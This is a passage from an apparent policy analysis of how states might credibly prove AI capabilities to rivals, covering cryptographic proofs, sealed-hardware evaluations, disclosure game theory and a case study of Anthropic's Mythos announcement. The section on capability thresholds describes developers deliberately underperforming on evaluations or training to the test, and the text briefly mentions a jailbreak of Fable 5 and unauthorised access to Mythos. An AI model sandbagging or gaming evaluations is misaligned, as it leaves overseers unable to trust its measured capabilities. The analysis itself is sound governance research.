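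A government could probably supply the computing power to prove an exam result. Suppose A's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. At FlashProve's rate, one chip would need a little over three days to prove the result, compared with about 175 days at zkLLM's rate. The longer answers would add to this time, but A could divide the work among many chips. Adapting a proof system to a leading model and its harness would be harder.

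### Running the test on a sealed machine

The alternative is attested evaluation, in which a trusted execution environment runs the test and certifies what it ran. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the computer's operating system cannot read the environment's memory. As the software loads, the hardware measures it and signs the measurements. Anyone who knows the correct measurements can then check that the expected program is running, a step called attestation.

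In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed using these environments to run safety benchmarks for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other, and built a prototype. In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners went further and tested one of Google's smaller private models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against a confidential benchmark (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, supplied test prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. No model had processed the prompts before, and they covered dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

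Google and AVERI first checked the signed measurements of the software. Each then sent its secret material to the machine in encrypted form, and the test could run only after both had approved the code. Because each side's code may itself contain secrets, the design lets a side black out parts of it. Those parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine, so the other side can accept code that it can't fully read.

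The pilot fell short of this design. Google's model used some proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code but accepted the test anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild some parts of the operating system to confirm the measurements. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a machine, but outsiders learned nothing from it about how the model performed.

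The sealed approach slows computation by less than 5 per cent, according to measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute tested the method with GPT-2 and public questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

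Model size is still a problem. The pilot used one NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips, even at one byte per parameter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that sealed environments were better suited to checks on a single chip than to work spread over a large cluster.

### Who holds the machine?

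A sealed machine is only as trustworthy as its maker and its operator. Trask and colleagues explain that the privacy of the computation depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. A Chinese official watching a similar test would have little reason to accept the certificate, because an American model would be running in an American data centre on chips designed by American companies.

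Physical attacks make this worse. Researchers with physical access to such machines have broken the protection of several kinds of chip, in some cases by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. A company renting a server can hope that the cloud provider keeps strangers out of the building, but this doesn't protect a model running in a building the rival owns.

If A holds the machine, A might extract the signing keys and forge a certificate for a score its model never achieved. If B holds it, B might copy the weights. The two could put the machine in a neutral country, guard it together and destroy it after the test. They could also repeat the test on a second machine with Chinese chips. This would make the score more credible, because forging it would require breaking both machines, but it would also make the weights less safe, because breaking either machine would be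 enough to steal them.

A mathematical proof avoids this problem because B can check it on a computer it already trusts, and A never hands over the weights. A proof is therefore the better choice between hostile states for an exam with fixed questions, if A can afford it. A sealed machine is more practical for long tasks such as attacking a network, but the two states have to agree on who controls it.

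### Hiding the questions

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, for instance to keep a test secret so that it stays usable. A rival state has a further reason for secrecy, because its questions can reveal where its own defences are weak.

In the procedure based on South's work, the commitment to the weights stops A from preparing for B's questions, but A still has to read the questions to run the model. A sealed machine can also hide the questions from A. Google says in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that hiding them matters particularly for sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests by government bodies.

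*Hashmarks* (2023) offers partial protection without special hardware. Experts write questions on a dangerous subject and publish them with hashes of the correct answers. A developer can hash its model's answer and check for a match, so the benchmark can test dangerous knowledge without publishing it. However, short answers are easy to guess, and the method doesn't hide the questions.

Hidden questions also create a risk for A. In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's replies. If B could do the same, it could ask A's model for material to train its own, or try to get A's model to describe how it was built, and A wouldn't know. A could insist that the machine release only a score, but then B couldn't read the answers to check that the marking was fair. They could agree to release a few randomly chosen answers after A had checked them for secrets, but A would then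 see some of the questions.

### From the score to the claim

A proof makes a score trustworthy but does not improve the test. If a benchmark's marking rule rejects correct answers, the proof will certify the wrong score. If A claims that its model could shut down B's air defences and proves that the model solved 90 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, B must still judge how closely those exercises resemble its own network. B could supply a more realistic test, but the closer the test is to the real network, the more B has to rely on the sealed machine to keep the test details secret from A.

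A could also try to prove one specific success. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines how an AI system might prove a conclusion while keeping the underlying data, such as the structure of a new drug, private. Similarly, A could in principle prove that it has an input that makes a certain program fail, without showing the input. But the statement has to name the program, so B would know where to search for the flaw. The proof would also not show that an AI model had found the flaw.

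B may also doubt that the model A tested is the one A uses. Ordinary customers already have this problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model being offered was the one evaluated. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that customers can't easily rerun a large model to check, and propose proofs that need less computation. In South's scheme, a developer can prove that a later answer came from the same committed weights, but a state is unlikely to do this for a rival during a military operation.

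This matters much more when A claims restraint than when it claims strength. A could prove that one model is harmless while keeping a dangerous one on other chips. But if A proves that it owns a powerful model, B has to assume that A can use it, unless running it on a large scale is too expensive.

### What the result itself reveals

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but B learns from that statement at least that the feat is possible. Sealed machines have a similar limit. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which is about protecting users' data, warns that even controlled outputs may reveal more than intended.

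In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls for "filterability" in AI monitoring. By this he means that a monitoring system should separate the fact it is meant to establish from everything else, and let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He points to recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that success in those tasks doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

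A rival can combine the results of several proofs to learn more than any one of them reveals. Suppose A agrees only to prove whether its model scores above a threshold that B chooses. B asks about 50 per cent, then 75 or 25 depending on the reply, and so on. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number score from 0 to 100. If B repeats this every month, it can also see how fast A is improving. Daley warns that a rival could compare such results with satellite images, hiring and power consumption, and analyse the stored data again later with better AI. Before agreeing to prove something, A therefore has to consider what B already knows and what B may ask next.

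## How much should be disclosed, and how coarsely?

A state can use a cryptographic proof or a sealed machine to reveal its model's exact score, or only whether the score passed a threshold. It can also choose to prove nothing. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

### Why silence looks like weakness

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. He can't lie about the number, because buyers can check it for free after the sale, but he can be vague. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. If he promises "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest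 number consistent with his statement, so he does best by stating the exact number.

If states could prove the strength of their AI systems without any downside, the strongest would do so. A rival would then lower its estimate of those that stayed silent, which would give the strongest of them a reason to prove their strength too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it would continue until only the weakest stayed silent, because they had nothing to gain by speaking.

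Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A government can read an AI company's test results the same way. If it knows that the company ran twenty tests and published only three comparable results, it can infer that the other seventeen were probably no better than the weakest of the three.

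But the government has to know about the twenty tests. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, which is often unrealistic for a secret AI programme. Suppose A's strength is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and B thinks there is an even chance that A has no test result to show. B then can't tell whether a silent state is withholding a poor result or has none. States with results below about 0.41 stay silent even though proof is free, and B estimates a silent state's strength at about 0.41.

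### What leakage does to unravelling

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983 for a manager who knows something about the value of an asset. As Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager discloses the information if it is good enough and otherwise withholds it, which is possible because disclosure has a cost.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its payoff is the strength its rival, B, believes it has, minus any damage from leakage. Proving its exact strength causes 0.20 of leakage damage.

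Suppose states with strength below t stay silent. B then estimates a silent state's strength at the group's average, t/2. A state exactly at t must be indifferent between proof and silence, so t − 0.20 = t/2, and t = 0.4. States below 0.4 therefore stay silent, and B estimates each one's strength at 0.2. A state with a strength of 0.3 would like B to know that it is stronger than 0.2, but proof would leave it with a payoff of only 0.1.

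In this example, states start to disclose at a level that is always twice the loss from leakage. If the loss were 0.10, only states below 0.2 would stay silent. If it were 0.50, no state would gain by proving anything. Zhu notes that the loss may shrink over time, which lowers the level. An AI secret also loses value as rivals catch up, so a state that has long been silent may publish its results simply because it has less to lose. B would then be wrong to infer that the state had become stronger.

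### A certificate with one threshold

Now suppose a state can also obtain a certificate showing that its strength is above 0.6 but not the exact figure. Leakage from the certificate is only 0.05. The strongest states that qualify may still want full proof, because the certificate groups them with weaker ones.

If states from 0.6 up to some level c take the certificate, B values each of them at the midpoint, (0.6 + c)/2. A state at c is indifferent between revealing its exact level and taking the certificate when c − 0.20 equals (0.6 + c)/2 − 0.05, so c is 0.9. By taking the certificate, a state at 0.9 loses 0.15 because B underestimates it and saves 0.15 in leakage. The table gives average payoffs.

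| Strength | Without the certificate | With the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Silence: 0.20 | Silence: 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Full proof: 0.30 | Full proof: 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Full proof: 0.55 | Certificate: 0.70 |
| Above 0.9 | Full proof: 0.75 | Full proof: 0.75 |

Averaged over all states, leakage falls from 0.12 to 0.075. A second threshold would reduce it further. If states could certify that they were above 0.4 or above 0.7, leaking the same 0.05 either way, no state would need full proof and average leakage would be 0.03.

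B's estimates average 0.5 in every version of the example, because B isn't fooled on average. A state can therefore gain reputation only at the expense of others, so before learning how strong it was, it would prefer that nobody could prove anything. But the payoffs leave out the main benefit of disclosure in the bargaining model, which is that accurate beliefs can prevent a war.

The best threshold depends on what B is deciding. If B will drop a territorial claim once it is sure that A's chance of victory exceeds 70 per cent, A only needs to prove that much. Proving that the chance is 95 per cent would reveal more without changing B's decision. If the two sides are dividing something they can split in any proportion, B's offer rises with every increase in A's proven strength, so a very strong state has more reason to prove its strength precisely.

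### Why unproven claims are vague

A state that can't prove its AI capabilities can only assert them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a fact, such as its own strength, and a listener who decides how to respond. Their interests partly conflict, and in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

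For example, suppose A's strength lies between 0 and 1, and B wants to make a concession exactly equal to it. A wants 0.1 more than that, but not much more, perhaps because a rival that thought A overwhelmingly strong might attack early. If B believed exact figures, A would add 0.1 to its own. But B can still believe A if A says only that it is weak, meaning below 0.3, or strong, meaning 0.3 or above. B then concedes 0.15 or 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. At a strength of exactly 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two concessions. Below 0.3 it prefers the smaller concession and above 0.3 the larger one, so it has no reason to lie.

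If A wanted at least 0.25 more than B was willing to give, B could learn nothing from A's statements. In many crises a state wants as large a concession as it can get, so a rival learns nothing from its bare claims, as Fearon found. Vague claims carry information only when the speaker also has something to lose by exaggerating.

### Choosing the test before the result

A state may do better if it can fix a reporting rule before anyone knows the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. With the paper's numbers applied to two states, B initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is strong, and will concede if it comes to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. With no evidence, B never concedes. If a test reveals the truth exactly, B concedes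 30 per cent of the time.

A gets more from a less exact test that every strong state passes and three out of seven weak states also pass. A then passes 60 per cent of the time, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those passes come from strong states, so a pass raises B's estimate to exactly 50 per cent and B concedes. A failure proves that A is weak, but B would not have conceded without the test either. B understands how the test works and still concedes twice as often as it would if it knew whether A was strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication can give A a better result on average.

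B, however, gains nothing from this test. It would be wrong 30 per cent of the time either way, by refusing to concede to a strong state without the test or by conceding to a weak one with it. If B has any say in the test, it will ask for a stricter one. If only one weak state in seven could pass, B would concede 40 per cent of the time and be wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is better for both sides than no test.

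The result assumes that A cannot change the rule or the report afterwards. If A runs the test alone and finds that its capabilities are weak, it will want to announce a pass. B knows this, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where the assumption is more realistic. American law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling any patients. A rating agency can learn every detail about a hospital and publish only a grade.

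An independent certifier could do the same for AI by testing a model thoroughly and releasing one of a few grades. A state usually can't make such a commitment alone, because no court would punish it for changing the rule in a crisis. But the state doesn't always have to promise to publish bad results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender can hide a result but can't falsify it, as long as the other side knows which test took place. B then treats a missing result as a failure, much as Grossman's buyers treat an unlabelled box.

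Secret rehearsals would spoil this arrangement. Suppose the test involves enough luck that a weak state has a three-in-seven chance of passing on each attempt. If A can try twice and show only the better result, a weak state passes 67 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise B's estimate only to 39 per cent, and B would not concede. B therefore has to know which test A took and how many times A tried it.

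A certifier may also give in to pressure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a leader whose central bank publishes an official report with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever the leader wants. The audience can't tell which has happened. A state can make up for a fairly weak certifier by choosing a stricter test, but only up to a point. In the example with a 30 per cent prior, suppose A can override its certifier a quarter of the time. If A chooses an official test that only about 24 per cent of weak states pass, B still concedes 60 per cent of the time. But once A can override the certifier more than three times in seven, the certificate is useless, because B never concedes, however strict the test is.

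### More information in a crisis

Sorokin and Winter (2026) apply similar ideas to conflict in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*. They model a crisis in which each side decides how far to escalate before giving way. Escalation raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. Each side has a private estimate of how much it would gain by winning. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if both sides' estimates become more accurate but no higher on average.

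The chance of peace rises when each side learns more about how much it would gain by prevailing. A side that learns it has little to gain gives way earlier, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives way. Suppose giving way is worth 1, prevailing is worth 1 plus the benefit, and disaster is worth 0. If each side's estimate of its benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the paper's formulas put the risk of disaster at about 16 per cent. If better information spreads the estimates evenly from 0 to 1, with the same average, the risk falls to about 13 per cent.

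This does not mean that a state should always help a rival learn more. Making only one side slightly better informed still raises the chance of peace if the two start out equal, but can lower it if they do not. Raising what both sides stand to gain makes peace less likely. Sorokin and Winter's model also can't settle how much of an AI system's ability to reveal, because each side's information in the model stays private and concerns its own stakes, not the other side's strength.

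Whoever decides what to disclose may not want peace either. Sorokin and Winter mention work by Hennigs on providing information to prevent conflict, but also a 2024 paper by Szydlowski in which someone chooses what to reveal about the two sides' relative strength to keep a conflict going. Two states that share a certifier therefore have to consider whether it would gain from a longer dispute.

### AI capability levels as messages

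AI companies already publish coarse statements about dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote these levels to decide what safeguards a model needs, not to demonstrate its capabilities to foreign governments.

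On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The system card, the safety report published with a model, described that classification as a precaution. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model at the Critical level.

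A rival could learn the pace of progress from the dates in this sequence, even though each label is coarse. OpenAI thought its best model had moved up one level in about seven months. The definition of Critical mentions unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the label also confirms that OpenAI considers finding such flaws possible. But the rival learns almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model or which flaws the model can find. The label is therefore a message much like the certificate in the earlier example.

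It is weaker than that certificate, however, because "cannot rule out" means only that OpenAI's evidence did not show the model to be below a level, not that the model has reached it. How much a rival should infer depends on how cautious OpenAI is. Suppose the rival starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the model reaches Critical, and OpenAI would always make the statement about a model that did. The estimate should rise to 46 per cent if OpenAI would also make the statement about half of the models that didn't, and to 81 per cent if it would do so for only a tenth of them.

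A company has good reason to be cautious about safety, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. But the same caution makes its message less convincing as a deterrent. The September statement was stronger because OpenAI said Astra was at the level instead of declining to rule it out.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. This gives a rival both a sign of strength and an upper limit, though the limit is less convincing because a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A state would also gain little by advertising this kind of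 ability, because a rival might suspect it of preparing to violate the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on such weapons.

### The company marks its own work

In each of these cases the company wrote the definition, chose the evidence and made the final judgement. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) independently considered existing definitions of dangerous abilities too vague. The paper warns that unclear definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, or too little, for fear that the law won't protect them when they report.

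A company has commercial reasons to rate its model too low or too high. A higher level can delay a release and restrict sales, but a reputation for having the most powerful model may attract customers and investors. The restrictions that accompany a label make it somewhat more credible than words alone. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A company that imposed the same limit on a model without those capabilities would give up sales without preventing any harm. But outsiders can't easily tell how much money the restriction costs.

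The published levels are also less binding than the commitment assumed in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. OpenAI announced its rule in advance, but it interprets the rule itself and can rewrite it, so a rival comparing labels from different years has to check that the definition hasn't changed. These companies normally publish an assessment when they release a major model, so a missing one would attract attention, but the lack of an assessment for an unreleased model may go unnoticed.

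A state can limit leakage by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and others who find evidence of dangerous AI abilities send it to a coordinator in the American government. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public learned of the ability. A state could adapt this by giving its own defenders the full test results and a rival only the capability level. The plan would fail if the rival obtained the full results through spying, and each additional recipient makes that more likely.

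### When the level becomes a target

If a label influences other states, governments and companies will try to obtain it. They could train a model on exercises resembling the official test, so that it passes without becoming much more capable in real operations. In the earlier example, suppose that states from 0.5 to 0.6 learn to pass the test for the 0.6 certificate at no extra cost. B eventually realises this and values the certificate less, which hurts the states that really qualify for it. Those from 0.6 to 0.8 still use it, but their payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Those from 0.8 to 0.9 go back to full proof and accept more leakage.

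A developer that wants to avoid safeguards may instead aim to stay just below the threshold. It could stop improving the model on the measured skill, or make less effort to draw out the model's best performance during the test. Two models with almost the same ability could then receive different labels, and a rival that relied on the labels would greatly overestimate the gap between them.

A fixed set of levels also can't show progress beyond the highest one. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a later model could be much better at hacking than Astra and still receive the same label. To show the difference, OpenAI would have to add a level or publish something more precise. Adding a level would reveal less, but it would also give laboratories trying to catch up a new goal that OpenAI had already defined.

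## What happened when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. About 50 organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The announcement was aimed at customers, regulators and people who defend computer networks, so any message to Beijing was a by-product. The case is still useful because Anthropic faced much the same problem as a state, which was how to make people believe in a capability without releasing it.

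Chinese officials also had reasons to see the announcement as more than a product launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted programme, listed China among the states behind serious cyberattacks. It argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and said the company was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Tech Brew reports that the Pentagon was one of the participants.

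### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on a few that maintainers had already fixed.

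One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they send each other, and OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. If an attacker sent a number about two billion away from the expected range, the subtraction overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the same number as both too low and too high, ran code that should have been unreachable, and crashed. A competent programmer could check this account against the old code. In another case, Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of certain servers, all without human help after the first request.

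Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. These exploits ran against a test program without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally confines a successful attack, so they do not show that Mythos could take over a Firefox user's computer.

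The post disclosed some costs and failures. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos had not broken into it remotely, although it had found ways for an ordinary user of a machine to take full control.

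Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

These disclosures revealed little about how Anthropic had trained Mythos, but they described how the company used it. Each copy of the model received a program's source code on an isolated computer, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and another copy later screened the reports. A rival could try the same procedure with its own model. Carlini and colleagues added that they had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This was probably the most valuable sentence in the post for a rival laboratory, since it implied that the laboratory could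 develop the same skill by continuing work it was already doing.

### The fifteen hashes

Anthropic published hashes for some of the flaws it could not describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the content, but it lets others check later that the document hasn't changed. The post contains fifteen hashes, which cover reports and exploits for browsers, operating systems, cryptography software, a smartphone lock screen and other targets.

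Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, that meant by 20 August at the latest. On 17 July the post still showed all fifteen hashes, and there is no public count of how many of the documents Anthropic has released. There also seems to be no published report of an outsider matching a hash to its document.

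The post describes a flaw in an unnamed virtual-machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, has thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in its own monitor, Firecracker. The two flaws sound alike, but only the hashed document could prove that they are the same.

In May Anthropic began a much larger public ledger, which lists a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to its dashboard (Anthropic 2026). The flaws had received 230 entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and 95 of those were visible. That gives a rough idea of how much has become public, but not how many hashes anyone has checked.

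Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that withdrawn entries stay in the ledger. The company therefore can't quietly delete its mistakes. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A sceptic should date each entry from the day outsiders could first see it.

Anthropic was also slow to disclose the flaws behind the hashes. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found in June that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that were past its own 90-day deadline. Anthropic then did not update the ledger until late August. These delays weaken the hashes as evidence, though perhaps not by much. By the time Anthropic can safely publish the document describing a flaw, the repair has usually shown that the flaw was real, so the hash mainly adds the date by which Anthropic knew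 of it.

### Did the claims hold up?

The best support for Anthropic's claims came from organisations that used the model on their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla had to write and ship those repairs, so its figure is harder to dismiss than a test score. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, were also partners and had some reason to speak up if the model disappointed them. But most of the totals reached the public through Anthropic, which at first bound the partners to confidentiality terms that it later loosened.

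Britain's AISI provided a more independent test. Mythos completed one of its simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 runs at first and in 6 of 10 later. Anthropic reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. Ten runs are too few to measure improvement well. If the true success rate had been 45 per cent both times, the second set would still have had at least three more successes than the first about one time in eight. But even three successes prove that the model could complete the attack, at least on a network that nobody was defending.

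Outside security firms checked many of the flaws Mythos reported in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May they and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved one of those ratings. Anthropic's own counts show that repairs came much more slowly than discoveries.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
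|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, and they leave out many reports that Anthropic had discovered were duplicates.

Critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticizes the 244-page system card for omitting the number of zero-days the model had found. Daniel Stenberg, who develops the data-transfer tool cURL, also thought the claims were inflated. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Mythos reported five flaws in cURL, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

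That result is unlikely to be bad luck. If nine in ten findings were real, the chance of two or fewer real ones in five would be under 1 per cent, even counting the ordinary bug as real. The success rate must vary widely between projects, or these findings had not gone through the checks behind Anthropic's figure.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability information, also examined the ledger nearly five months after the launch. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers agreed with such a rating for only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also noticed that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202), and he questioned whether so many findings could be real. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false finding, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a report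 and computes a new hash. The gap in severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Still, a rival that halved Anthropic's count of severe flaws would have credited the model with finding thousands.

### Who else got in?

Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had had access to Mythos since the day it was announced. Fortune (2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at another company, who thought that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model and that a leak "was bound to happen".

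Semafor has separately reported a more serious suspicion, that people linked to China had also gained access. If it is true, some people in China could have tested the claims for themselves, which would have made Anthropic's announcement more convincing there than the company intended. They could also have collected outputs for distillation.

Neither kind of access would by itself give anyone the weights. Anthropic had also accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code in late March for Claude Code, the harness in which Mythos ran during its searches.

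### The June directive

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. A week later it released two newer models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected users. On 12 June the American government sent it an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

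The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's reasoning is not public, so this is only Anthropic's side of the dispute.

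The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. These dates come from a notice written for Claude and reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

The directive is better evidence that American officials were nervous than that they had established what the models could do. It concerned a possible failure of safeguards and lasted eighteen days. A Chinese analyst could have taken it as a costly signal, since Washington had interrupted a major American company's business to keep foreigners away from its models. But the cost fell on Anthropic and its customers, and a government could impose that cost out of caution, or by mistake, without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

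The episode also shows how little control a company has over the message it sends. In April Anthropic chose who could use its model, but by June the government could overrule that choice within a day, without explaining why to the public or, according to Anthropic, to the company.

### How China responded

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary from April, found that few observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. The mood was closer to grudging respect, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". Observers disagreed mainly about what Anthropic was trying to do.

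GeekPark, a technology outlet, published a sympathetic article arguing that Anthropic had to publicise the threat to get defenders to act, but could not open up the model without risking a catastrophe. Founder Park, its sister publication, imagined Anthropic charging companies for protection from the flaws its model could find, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". It also worried that lagging laboratories could not distil a model they could not query, or even find out how it solved problems.

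An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that, if everything in Anthropic's post was true, half the people in his profession should jump into a river. He later said he was exaggerating. He thought the published flaws were not terrible in themselves, and that it was more important how little skill an attacker would need. He had taken the repaired flaws much as Anthropic intended, as evidence of a general ability.

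The most hostile reading came from China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm. They expected the Glasswing programme to widen the gap in AI security and leave China more exposed to attack. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as everyone else. Glasswing's partners could learn of flaws in that software early and repair their systems, while Chinese companies had to search for the flaws alone.

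None of these people spoke for the Chinese government. A Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The request suggests that somebody there took the model seriously, but asking took little effort, and a sceptic who wanted to test the claims would have asked too. Press reports in August described Chinese officials as anxious about the model, as one would expect if they believed the claims, but second-hand accounts of a government's mood are weak evidence.

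No public evidence clearly ties a change in Chinese policy or spending to Mythos. China already had plenty of reasons to spend on cyber defence and its own AI models, so even a sharp increase after April would be hard to attribute to one announcement. Budget documents or internal orders that mention the model would be much better evidence, but a government has little reason to publish them.

### Belief without reassurance

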